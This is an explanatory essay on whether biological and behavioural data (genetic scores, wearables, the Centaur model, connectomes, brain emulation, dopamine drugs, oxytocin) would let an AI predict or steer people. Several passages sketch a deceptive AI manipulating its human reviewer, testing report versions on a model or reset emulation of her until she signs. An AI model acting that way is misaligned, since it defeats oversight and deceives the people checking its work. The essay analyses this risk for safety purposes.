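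A polygenic score combines the tiny effects of a great many genetic differences. People's DNA is mostly the same, but there are millions of places where one person commonly has a different letter from another. Researchers go through these places in a very large sample and estimate how much each extra copy of a particular letter raises or lowers a trait on average. A person usually has 0, 1 or 2 copies. Her score is the sum of her copies, each multiplied by its estimated effect:

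score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

Here x is the number of copies she has at a given place, β is the estimated effect of one copy, and m is the number of places.

*Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families* (Okbay, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of education and genes. It used data from 3,037,499 people of European ancestry and found 3,952 places in the genome clearly associated with years of schooling. At the median place, one extra copy of the genetic variant went with 1.4 more weeks of school. The study's genetic score explained 12.0% of the variation in schooling among older Americans and 15.8% in a younger group, on top of what age, sex and ancestry explained.

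The score separates groups well. In the younger sample, 7% of people in the lowest tenth of scores had a college degree, compared with 71% in the highest tenth. But education varied so much among people with the same score that, according to Okbay and colleagues, the score cannot meaningfully predict how much any one person will get. It also works poorly outside the population it came from. Among Americans of African ancestry, it explained 1.3% of the variation in education in the older sample and 2.3% in the younger one.

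Even within the original population, much of the score's predictive power doesn't come from the effects of a person's own genes. Parents pass on money, books and a neighbourhood along with their DNA, and all of these affect how long a child stays in school. Siblings mostly share this background, but chance decides which of their parents' genes each of them gets, so researchers can compare siblings to find out how much a person's own DNA matters. Using mainly sibling data, Okbay and colleagues found that the association between the score and schooling shrank to 0.556 of its original size. Explained variation is proportional to the square of the association, so a person's own genes account for about 31% of the variation the score explains. For height, the share was 83%.

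Other studies have found similar drops. In *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction*, predictions of IQ and of grades in GCSEs, the exams that English pupils take at 16, were a little under 50% weaker within families, while predictions of height were only 12% weaker. *Within- and between-family genetic effects on educational achievement* (2026) attributes between 10% and 65% of the scores' predictive power for achievement at school to differences in environment. Family income and status accounted for some or all of this environmental share. The results did not vary systematically with children's ages or countries' school systems.

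Partners' genetic scores for education are much more alike than their similar schooling would explain. The correlation between their scores was 0.175, while schooling alone predicted 0.031. Partners may have met because they lived in the same area or came from the same social class. Whatever the reason, this resemblance helps tie genes to circumstances in the next generation.

A score can also predict a trait without showing how the trait comes about. In 1972, the sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a country that refused to send red-haired children to school. Genes for red hair would then predict illiteracy, even between siblings, because only the red-haired child would be kept at home. Someone who knew only the score might look for the cause in the brain and not think to change the school rules.

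A polygenic score has another drawback for an AI that wanted to mislead a reviewer. The reviewer's DNA barely changes from day to day, so although the score might help predict her education, it can't help predict whether she will read every page on a given day or sign without looking.

### Body signals

Signals from a watch change from day to day, so they might track a person's mood better. The model of new depression in *Longitudinal wearable monitoring and polygenic risk for incident major depressive disorder* used such data and scored 0.703. Suppose that this score is an AUC, that risk follows a bell curve, and that 5 in every 100 people become depressed during the study. If doctors followed up the tenth of people with the highest predicted risk, about 14 in every 100 of them would become depressed. That is nearly three times the usual rate, but most of the group would not become depressed,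 and more than two-thirds of the people who did would be outside it.

Predictions can be much better when a model has data on the person's history. In 2024, Dongju Lim and colleagues used sleep and waking data from 168 patients with mood disorders to predict whether each would have an episode the next day. The AUC was 0.80 for depressive episodes and 0.98 for manic ones. But the models were trained on the patients' own sleep records and past episodes, and the patients were already known to have mood episodes.

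Behaviour is much harder to predict for people the model has never seen. In 2022, Xuhai Xu and colleagues retested nine published methods for detecting depression from phones and wearables. Using data from more than 500 people at two institutions, they checked whether a method trained on one institution or year worked on another. None of the nine generalised well. Eight techniques that other researchers had developed to help models work on new data did hardly any better than giving everyone the most common answer. Xu and colleagues' own method did better, though by their account only slightly. A company would therefore learn very little about a reviewer who refused to hand over her watch data, but it might predict her behaviour much better if she had worn a company watch for a year.

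### From correlations to bits

Mutual information makes these results easier to compare. For two quantities that are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve, it depends only on their correlation r:

I = −½ log₂(1 − r²)

The formula measures how much one quantity narrows the range of likely values for the other. Knowing the first multiplies the spread of the second by √(1 − r²), and each halving of the spread counts as one bit. A correlation of 0.8 reduces the spread to 60% and gives about 0.74 bits. A correlation of 0.3 gives about 0.07 bits, and 0.1 gives about 0.007. For weak correlations, the information is roughly proportional to r², so halving the correlation leaves about a quarter of the information.

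The table treats the main results as if they met this condition. The last column shows how often someone could correctly guess whether a person is in the upper or lower half.

| Predictor | Trait | Correlation | Bits | Correct half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median brain feature (Marek and colleagues) | Various | 0.01 | 0.00007 | 50.3% |
| Best single feature that replicated (Marek and colleagues) | Various | 0.16 | 0.02 | 55% |
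| Whole-brain model (Marek and colleagues) | Crystallised intelligence | 0.39 | 0.12 | 63% |
| Best connectivity method (Marraffini and colleagues) | Cognitive ability | 0.57 | 0.28 | 69% |
| Polygenic score (Okbay and colleagues) | Years of schooling | 0.35–0.40 | 0.09–0.12 | 61–63% |
| The same score, direct effect of own genes only | Years of schooling | About 0.20 | 0.03 | 57% |

On an IQ scale, where the usual spread is 15 points, even the best brain result would reduce that spread only to about 12. The formula doesn't apply to the wearable data, because becoming depressed is a yes-or-no event. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, the model that included wearable data would remove about 0.02 of the 0.29 bits of uncertainty about whether each person will become depressed.

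The formula for bits leaves out several things that matter for safety. It is based on correlation, so it misses relationships that don't follow a straight line and facts that are informative only in combination, such as the time of day and a reviewer's body clock. It also measures only one predictor at a time. Fifty unrelated measurements that each had a correlation of 0.1 with the same trait would together explain half of its variation, so a system with many weak signals could predict the trait much better than any one of them would allow.

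The number of bits also doesn't show what the information is about. The studies mostly predict test scores, diagnoses and years in school, but the builders of a medical AI would worry about whether somebody will read the appendix this afternoon. A hundredth of a bit about that could be more useful to a deceptive system than a whole bit about that person's vocabulary. And because mutual information is the same in both directions, it can't show whether changing the predictor would change the behaviour.

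### A model trained on behaviour itself

An AI can learn to predict people's behaviour from their past choices, without any biological data. The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built from the language model Llama 3.1 and describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as plain text, including every choice each participant made. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people, in tasks such as gambling, memorising and learning which option pays best. They kept Llama's own parameters fixed and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained the new parameters only to predict people's responses, which took about five days on a single processor.

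Centaur was tested on a tenth of the participants, whose data had been held back from training. Each model's score was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what a person actually did, averaged over all responses, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, equivalent to typically giving the real choice a probability of 64%. Models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks averaged 0.56, equivalent to 57%, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. Llama scored 0.58 without the extra training, so a general language model already predicted these choices almost as well as the psychologists' models.

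Centaur also predicted choices better than the models it was compared with when the experiments changed. In one training task, players travel to distant planets by spaceship in search of treasure. In the test version, they travelled by magic carpet. Centaur scored 0.51 (lower is better), compared with 0.61 for a specialised model and 0.69 for guessing evenly between two options. Its advantage over guessing was about 0.26 bits per choice. Another test used a game with three options, although the training data included only games with two options or more than three. Centaur scored 0.42, while a specialised model fitted to the most similar training experiment scored 0.98. Centaur also did better than Llama on logic problems, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data.

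The 0.26 bits are not directly comparable with the figures for brain scans, because they concern a single choice and the model's input included the player's earlier choices in the same session. But a system whose reports repeatedly go to the same reviewer would have a similar record of that reviewer's earlier choices.

Binz and colleagues also checked whether Centaur's internal states resembled human brain activity. They used those states to predict activity in each brain region of 94 people who were scanned while playing the treasure game. Centaur's internal states gave better predictions than Llama's, even though its training had included no brain data. In a second test, in which five people read sentences in a scanner, Centaur's advantage was tiny and was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled all the model's layers. The first result suggests that learning to predict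 people's choices can bring a model's internal states somewhat closer to measured brain activity, but it doesn't show that the model reaches its answers the way people do.

Several critics think Centaur explains little about human thought. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a path towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanisms and could probably fit any sufficiently regular data, whether or not the data came from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise questions whether matching people's behaviour shows that a model works as they do, and *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) disputes the claim that Centaur covers every domain. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported in 2025 that it could recall as many as 256 digits in order, whereas most people manage about seven. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions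 in some experiments with an order to always answer "J", Centaur often still predicted the original participants' choices. This suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the answers and was not really following the task.

Binz and colleagues answer part of this in their original paper. They tested Centaur in a game of predicting the moves of either humans or an artificial player. Like the human participants, Centaur predicted humans much better than the artificial player (64% correct against 35%), so it doesn't predict everything equally well. They also present Centaur as a step towards a theory of the mind, and give an example. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and a simple theory of decision-making got wrong, then used these to correct the theory. The corrected theory fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did, and a person could understand it. This is a fair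 defence of Centaur as a scientific tool, though it means the explanation has to come from somewhere other than Centaur.

The criticism should not reassure people auditing an AI much, because a system that predicts which reports they will approve is a threat whether or not it has a theory of why they approve them. Centaur is a limited example. Its data come mostly from low-stakes choices in experiments, made by participants largely from rich Western countries, and lack details such as age and personality that would help it tell people apart. But Binz and colleagues suggest using it to try out experiments on simulated participants and find the designs with the largest effects. A system with a good enough model of its reviewers could use the same method to test versions of a report and send the one they are most likely to approve.

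## Would complete knowledge of the brain amount to knowledge of the mind?

Researchers who predict people from brain scans mostly look for correlations, without any account of how a brain produces behaviour. An AI that had such an account might do far better. That possibility is the basis of the most general argument against separating bodily from psychological knowledge:

1. A person's nervous system produces her behaviour.
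2. A good enough physical model of her nervous system would therefore predict her behaviour.
3. A system that can predict her behaviour has the knowledge that the builders of a medical AI wanted to leave out.
4. So with enough knowledge of bodies and enough computing power, no line between body and mind survives.

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that nervous systems produce behaviour, though hormones from the rest of the body and what happens to the person also contribute. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether predicting someone's behaviour with a physical model amounts to knowing her mind. Whether such a model could predict her behaviour is a question for biologists.

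### What the Martians miss

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes Martians to whom humans are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. The Martians know physics perfectly and can follow every particle on Wall Street. They can predict, days in advance, the ink marks on the paper tape that gives the closing Dow Jones average, without supposing that anybody believes or wants anything. If they can do this without attributing beliefs to anyone, then perhaps beliefs exist only in the eyes of observers who are too limited to do the physics. Dennett credits this objection to the philosopher Robert Nozick.

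Dennett accepts that the Martians can make their predictions, but denies that they know everything. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 General Motors shares, they foresee the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But he or countless other people could have placed the same order with countless different movements, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Martians who don't see this miss a real pattern, visible only to an observer who thinks in terms of beliefs and desires.

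He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They hear Mrs Gardner answer the phone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but the human's success looks like magic to him because he has to calculate the whole journey, including the moment when the car slows at a junction five miles away and so avoids a crash.

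The contest also shows that a model of one brain can predict only how a person would respond to a given input. To predict what the person does in the world, the Martian must model the road, the other drivers and the wine shop as well.

Predicting physical movements is still enough to steer someone if you control the input. A Martian who wanted a reviewer's signature could calculate what her hand would do after she read one version of a report, then another, until a version produced the right ink marks. If the report has 20 sentences and each has two possible wordings, there are about a million versions. Somebody who understood the reviewer might try only three, while the Martian might have to work through them all. But if each wording had its own separate effect on how close she came to signing, he would need only 21 calculations, one for the original and one for each change. So steering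 her without seeing Dennett's pattern takes more calculation, though sometimes not much more.

Dennett points out that his own story has a flaw, because a Martian who bets with a human is already treating that human as someone with beliefs. He concludes that the Martians might fail to notice that humans have minds, but could not lack the concepts of belief and desire, because beings that observe, theorise and communicate must apply them to themselves. If he is right, an AI clever enough to plan its own research might already have these concepts from its own case, and would only need to apply them to people. It therefore seems sensible that MIRI's list of dangerous subjects includes reasoning about one's own goals. The argument would not apply to a program that only calculates how molecules move, since Dennett would not count that as theorising.

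### Octopuses, money and jade

Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, attacked the view that pain is a state of the brain. Its defenders must find a physical and chemical state that every creature in pain is in, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Putnam admitted that such a state might exist. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and are almost identical, so perhaps the physical basis of pain also evolved to be the same. But the view has to hold for every psychological state, so a single exception would refute it. He thought it overwhelmingly probable that hunger, for example, takes different physical forms in a mammal and an octopus.

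According to Putnam, hungry animals have in common the way their hunger works. It has typical causes, leads to typical behaviour, and interacts with other states in typical ways. This view, which philosophers call functionalism, implies that someone could know a good deal about how an animal is likely to behave without knowing what its brain is made of.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to every science above physics. His example is Gresham's law, the economic rule that bad money drives out good. Every payment is a physical event covered by the laws of physics, but people pay with strings of shell beads, dollar bills or signed cheques. A physical description that fitted every payment would be an enormous list of unlike things joined by "or", and no law of physics would include it. Fodor expected psychology and neurology to be related in the same way. Each thought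 may be an event in somebody's brain, but the categories psychologists need, such as fear or hope, would match no category in neurology. He added that even if people could look directly at brains, they would not yet know what to look for.

Putnam and Fodor can both accept that nervous systems produce behaviour and that a complete physical account would predict it, but they object to step 3. A system could have the whole physical account and still lack psychology, because it would not have psychology's categories.

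Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted much of this but drew the opposite conclusion. "Jade" is the name of two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If people examined millions of pieces of jade, found them all green, and then discovered that every piece was jadeite, they would have learned nothing about nephrite. "Jade is green" is therefore two laws, one for each mineral. If pain is as physically varied as Putnam and Fodor claim, then it is like jade, and evidence that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious would be no reason to expect the same of Martians with differently built brains. Human pain, reptile pain and so on would each have a separate science, reducible to the biology of the species concerned, and there would be no science of pain in general.

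A medical AI has only one species of patient, so it does not matter to its builders that hunger is different in an octopus. Kim also argues that a particular pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that underlies it, since otherwise those powers would have come from nowhere. If so, a system that tracked the physical state would track everything that makes a person in pain behave as she does.

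Kim's reductions need bridge laws, which are statements such as "a human is in pain exactly when her neurons are in state N". It is hard to see how anyone could get such a law from neurology alone. Someone has to find people who are in pain, usually by asking them, and then see what their neurons are doing. An AI that never saw people's reports of pain could know every physical fact about state N, including that people in that state cry out and take tablets, without knowing that it hurts.

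A more practical objection to Kim is that even people may be too different from one another. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit that drives the stomach muscles of lobsters and crabs. Hundreds of thousands of them produced much the same normal rhythm, despite having widely different connection strengths and mixtures of ion channels. Kim had anticipated this sort of objection, and replied that neuroscientists would hardly bother with their work if people's brains differed that much, and that even if they did, each person's psychology would still reduce to her own biology. That may settle the metaphysical question, but a system that had learned to predict one reviewer from her neurons might have to learn from scratch to predict another.

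Philosophers still disagree. McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, rejects Kim's claim that psychological categories would have no place in science. Fodor later replied that only God gets to decide whether there are laws about pains. Loewer (2019), in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, thinks that this answers the question in a sense, but calls the view "immensely implausible". Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro dispute a premise that the others share, that one psychological state often takes different physical forms. According to a review, *Thomas W Polger and Lawrence A Shapiro The Multiple Realization Book*, they think philosophers have greatly exaggerated how often this happens. If they are right, the categories of psychology and neurology may match better than Fodor expected.

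But this dispute is about which categories belong in science, while the builders of a medical AI want to keep the system from gaining a way to influence people's behaviour. A physical prediction of behaviour would give it one whatever vocabulary the prediction used, so the reviewer would still sign even if Fodor were right about everything.

### From worms to mice

The claim that a physical model would predict behaviour is, at least for now, the weaker part of the argument. The best animal to test it on is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published its connectome, a map of its neurons and their connections, which they traced from thousands of electron microscope images.

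Forty years later, models built from that map can reproduce particular behaviours, but none predicts what a worm will do in general. In 2024, for example, Mengdi Zhao and colleagues simulated 136 of the neurons in detail and connected them to a simulated body, which zigzagged towards food much as a real worm does. The map doesn't give the strengths of the connections, so they had to adjust these to fit recordings from living worms.

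The map leaves out other things too. Francesco Randi and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often did not travel as the anatomy would suggest, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach other neurons without any direct connection. Shay Stern and colleagues found in 2017 that individual worms also had lasting differences in how much they roamed, although they were genetically identical and raised under the same conditions.

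Results from the fruit fly are much more encouraging. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated a fly's central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Every simulated neuron followed the same simple rule. It added up the signals it received, with the total gradually decaying, and fired if the total reached a threshold. The connectome gave the number of contacts between each pair of neurons, and a prediction of each neuron's chemical messenger determined whether it excited or inhibited the neurons it connected to. The team then activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar and checked whether activity reached the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube.

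The researchers compared the simulation with living flies in which they had turned particular neurons on or off. The model correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to sugar and that a fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted that bitter tastes would suppress the response to sugar, and it identified a small circuit that makes flies groom their antennae. About nine in ten of the 164 predictions they tested were correct.

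This is remarkable for such a crude model, and it is evidence that wiring alone can sometimes predict behaviour. The hit rate is slightly inflated because most neurons in a fly have nothing to do with feeding, and those are easier to predict correctly. The behaviours were also close to reflexes. The simulated brain is inactive until someone stimulates it, and it has no internal states, such as hunger, to make one meal more attractive than another.

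The mapping of mammal brains is much further behind. In April 2025 the American MICrONS consortium published data in *Nature* on one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about a five-hundredth of its brain. The researchers first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. They then killed it, cut the tissue into more than 25,000 slices and used AI to trace some 200,000 cells and 523 million connections.

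Eric Wang and colleagues published a related model in the same issue. They trained a neural network on recordings from several mice to predict how neurons in the visual cortex respond to video. With a little extra data, it could predict the responses of a new mouse, and it also worked on kinds of video it had never seen in training, such as moving dots. It could also predict some anatomical features of the neurons, including their type. But they built the model from recorded activity, not from the wiring, and its inputs included the mouse's running and pupil size. The mouse's behaviour therefore helped to predict the activity of its neurons, whereas the argument from physical knowledge depends on prediction in the other direction.

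The most thorough recent assessment for human brains is *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), which estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The field has progressed since 2008. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has dropped from about $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Large computer clusters have also run simplified simulations with nearly as many neurons as a human brain, but these simulations don't reproduce the wiring of any actual person's brain. At $100 per neuron, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace than those of fish.

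Besides money, the main obstacle to modeling a brain is a lack of data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Researchers also still can't work out how a neuron behaves from its structure, and they don't know which details matter. Hormones, non-neuronal cells and the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond might all turn out to be necessary.

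Mapping a brain at this level also means removing it, fixing it with chemicals and slicing it up, so an AI could not get the connectome of a living reviewer. At best it could use a dead person's brain, but the worms and the lobster circuit suggest that one individual can be a poor guide to another.

None of this refutes the claim that a good enough model would predict behaviour, because the worm's connectome is plainly not a good enough model. It does show that such a model would need far more than a map of connections. The worm is the only animal whose map is 40 years old, and the hard part has been working out everything else the model would need.

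### Running a brain without understanding it

Even a perfect simulation of a brain might explain little, as Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They treated the MOS 6502, the chip design behind the Atari games console of the 1970s, as a brain. They had its complete wiring and a simulation of all 3,510 transistors, which could run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Engineers already understood the chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the standard methods of neuroscience gave the right answers.

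Neuroscientists learn what parts of a brain do by seeing what goes wrong when those parts are damaged, so Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling certain transistors stopped one game and left the other two running. Such transistors do small general jobs, like part of an addition, so it would be a mistake to call one of them the *Donkey Kong* transistor. Other transistors switched on and off in step with the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, as some neurons do with features of an image, but this had little to do with their function. A method for finding common patterns of activity picked up the chip's clock, but only someone who already knew about the clock would have recognised it. None of the analyses revealed how the chip fetches instructions and carries them out.

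Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from microprocessors. Brains are slower, do vastly more at once and evolved without a designer. They also lose single neurons all the time with no visible effect, whereas a chip may fail without one transistor. A more serious objection is that the 6502 is a general-purpose machine whose behaviour depends on a program stored elsewhere, so looking for *Space Invaders* in it is a bit like looking for a novel in a typewriter. Parts of the brain, by contrast, are specialised, and doctors found the visual area at the back of the head partly by studying soldiers with wounds there. A competent neuroscientist would also study more behaviours than three video games.

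These objections are good, and the experiment is weak evidence that neuroscience will fail. But Jonas and Kording had a working simulation of the chip the whole time. Anyone could have pressed a button in the simulated game and seen what happened on the screen without knowing what a transistor was.

The same would be true of a simulated brain. An AI could show it a report, record whether it approved, return it to its earlier state and show it a different report. This is the Martian's method, and it needs no theory of mind. The simulated reviewer would not remember the earlier versions, so the system could repeat the test as many times as its computing time allowed. Rules against learning psychology would not cover this, since every fact in the simulation would be about cells and molecules.

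Getting a reviewer's signature through knowledge of their brain would be extremely hard, however. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the causes inside a brain, from a simulation, which only matches its outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate her style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. A simulation might well be enough to predict whether a reviewer will approve a familiar kind of report. An AI system would be able to predict people from their words and past choices, as Centaur does, long before it could predict them from their neurons.

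### The simulation as a person

A faithful emulation of a human brain would be a human model in the fullest sense. Most human models include little about a person beyond what helps with some prediction. An emulation would have the person's beliefs, fears and blind spots, because it would have whatever in the brain gives rise to them. Nobody could remove the psychology and keep the biology, because the same numbers in the computer would represent both.

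Doctors still have good reasons to want an emulated brain. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope of testing neurological and psychiatric treatments on emulated brains faster and more cheaply than in living patients. A medical AI could therefore arrive at a complete human model by getting better at the medicine its builders asked for. Zanichelli and colleagues also mention that some people hope AI built like a human brain would be easier to align with human values, which is nearly the opposite of the hope behind domain-restricted AI.

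Emulating a brain might also create a person, as functionalism suggests. If pain is whatever state has the right causes and effects, and an emulation reproduces all of them, then the emulation can be in pain. The philosopher John Searle disagreed, arguing that a simulated brain need not feel anything, just as a simulated storm gets nobody wet. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical structure of a system, also deny that an ordinary digital computer could be conscious, however well its program imitated a brain. Neither side has a test that would settle the matter, because a faithful emulation would insist that it was conscious whether or not it was.

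In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg proposed that, as a precaution, we assume an emulation may have whatever mental properties the original had and treat it accordingly. He suggested giving emulated laboratory animals simulated painkillers. The rule would be much harder to follow with a human emulation. Resetting the simulated reviewer after each report would erase whatever she had lived through since the last one, and a medical AI testing an antidepressant would first need a depressed emulation.

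## Do drugs, and data about drugs, give control over what people do?

A drug can change someone's behaviour without anyone having to simulate a brain. Some people with Parkinson's disease start gambling compulsively after a change of medicine, despite having had no interest in gambling before. Drugs can powerfully change a person's state, for example by making him more impulsive, but there is little evidence that they can steer him to a chosen belief or act, which would take much more control. Such cases are therefore only weak evidence that a system with enough knowledge of chemistry could control people while knowing nothing about their minds.

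### Gambling on Parkinson's medicine

Parkinson's disease kills neurons that release dopamine, which leaves patients slow and stiff. Dopamine agonists, one of the main treatments, activate dopamine receptors. They also act on the brain's reward pathways. *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease* (Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira, 2026) lists gambling, hypersexuality, impulsive shopping and binge eating among the side effects, which doctors call impulse control disorders.

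In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published DOMINION, a survey of 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada. Of the patients taking a dopamine agonist, 17.1% had at least one impulse control disorder, compared with 6.9% of the others. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) reported almost the same rates from Luxembourg, 15.4% and 6.9%.

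Surveys like these can't prove that the drugs cause the problems, since doctors tend to give agonists to younger patients, who are more prone to such problems anyway. Later work makes it hard to attribute them to anything else. In 2013 Weintraub's team reported that newly diagnosed patients who had not yet taken any medicine had these symptoms about as often as healthy people. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed 411 French patients for up to five years. They estimated that 51.5% of those who had ever taken an agonist developed a disorder in that time, against 12.4% of those who never had. When patients stopped taking the drug, the problem gradually went away.

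Reported rates of impulse control disorders depend heavily on how cases are counted. Martins, Faria and colleagues (2021), in *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists*, give a range of 2.6% to 34.8% for patients with Parkinson's disease. In Shanghai, Wang, Wei and Xiao (2016), in *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients*, had a specialist interview everyone who seemed to have a problem, and counted nine cases among 217 patients. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, reports at least one such behaviour in about 45% of patients, but it includes excessive hobbies.

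Still, this is about the strongest evidence that any ordinary medicine changes what people do, and it shows only weak control. If a doctor gave an agonist to a random half of a group of patients, the doctor's choice would carry about 0.02 bits of information about who had a disorder at DOMINION's rates, and about 0.13 bits at Corvol's five-year rates. On the same measure, a system that got the decision it wanted from a reviewer 90% of the time would score 0.53 bits. The drug figures also count any disorder as a success. Someone who wanted a patient to gamble would do worse, because the patient might start shopping compulsively instead.

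### Where the craving comes from

In a 2004 experiment by Michael Frank and colleagues, patients with Parkinson's disease saw pairs of unfamiliar symbols and learned by trial and error which one was more often correct. On their dopamine medication, they were better at choosing symbols that had usually been correct, and off it they were better at avoiding symbols that had usually been wrong. The usual explanation is that dopamine neurons fire more when a result is better than expected and pause when it is worse. A drug that keeps the receptors active masks the pause, so the patient learns less from losses. A patient who gambles may therefore keep betting despite losing.

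A simple invented model shows why the same drug has different effects on different people. Let the pull of an activity be

pull = w × learned reward − cost

where w is the weight a person gives to rewards in general, and the learned reward is what experience has taught her to expect from that activity. Anna has learned to expect a reward of 4 from the casino and 1 from the shops, while Bea expects 1 from the casino and 4 from the shops. Both activities cost 5. When w is 1, every pull is negative and both women stay at home. If a drug raises w to 2, the casino's pull on Anna goes up to 3 and the shops' pull on Bea goes up to 3, while the other two pulls remain negative. The drug has sent Anna to the casino and Bea to the shops, and nothing in its chemistry would have told anyone which woman would go where.

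The clinical evidence is consistent with this. The Spanish study *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders* reports that higher doses of agonists carried more risk, and that affected patients more often had a history of such disorders or an impulsive personality before they fell ill. In DOMINION, risk was higher for patients with a family history of gambling problems and for those living in the United States rather than Canada. Eating was the most common problem in PRISM, affecting 23.2% of patients, while gambling affected 4.2%. In a smaller Brazilian study, *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder*, half of the 42 affected patients binged on food.

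Somebody who knew a patient's history could do more. A casino with a list of customers on dopamine agonists could send them free chips, and would probably profit. It would be steering their behavior, and the drug would amplify the effect. But the casino would be relying on its psychological knowledge of gamblers, and the only pharmacological information it would need is who takes the drugs.

Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, seems to reduce craving. It imitates GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite, and some patients noticed that they had also lost interest in alcohol. Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, randomly assigned 48 adults who were not seeking treatment for their drinking to nine weeks of the drug or a placebo. In a laboratory session at the end, the semaglutide group drank less alcohol than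 the placebo group. At home they reported weaker cravings and had fewer drinks on the days when they drank, but they did not drink on fewer days.

An earlier trial of exenatide, a related drug, shows that a change in the brain can be only loosely tied to a change in behavior. According to *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*, Klausen and colleagues enrolled 127 patients for 26 weeks, and only 58 completed the trial. *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* describes brain scans in which exenatide weakened the response of reward regions to alcohol cues. Yet exenatide did not reduce heavy drinking days significantly more than placebo in the group as a whole. It did so only among obese patients, in an analysis Klausen and colleagues called exploratory.

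Larger trials of semaglutide are on the way. By May 2026, researchers had published only three randomised trials of this family of drugs for alcohol problems. *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder* lists a completed trial of semaglutide tablets with 135 people, and one with 270 people who have liver disease from drinking. If the early result holds up, it will be very good news for people who want to drink less. But it will not let anyone choose what those people do instead, and the effect isn't confined to alcohol. Semaglutide also lowers appetite for food, and the smokers in the 2025 trial cut down on cigarettes.

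### Oxytocin and trust

For some years oxytocin looked more like a tool for steering people than any of these drugs, because it seemed to increase trust. It is a hormone that helps start labour and the flow of breast milk, and in many mammals it strengthens social bonds. Trust is directed at somebody, so a drug that made people trust whoever was in front of them would be far more useful to a manipulator than one that made them crave whatever they already liked.

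The idea became popular after an experiment that Michael Kosfeld and colleagues published in 2005. They used the trust game. *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* describes its rules: an investor hands some money to a stranger, the experimenter triples it, and the stranger decides how much to give back. Kosfeld's team gave 12 units to each of 58 male investors, half of whom had taken oxytocin and half a placebo. The oxytocin group handed over 9.6 units on average, compared with 8.1 in the placebo group, and 45% of them handed over everything, compared with 21%. Oxytocin made no difference when a random draw replaced the stranger, so it did not seem merely to make the men more willing to take risks.

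With 29 men in each group, the result was only just significant on a one-sided test. According to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, a 2015 review counted six studies that had failed to replicate it. The senior researcher on the original experiment then joined a much larger repetition. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues published their method and planned analysis in advance, tested 677 men, and had a better than 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the first one. When the players had met briefly beforehand, as in 2005, oxytocin had no effect on how much they handed over. The team concluded that the general claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed". In a second version, without any contact between the players, there was a hint that oxytocin might increase trust among unusually distrustful men, but the team found this only after looking through the data and said that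 it needed confirming.

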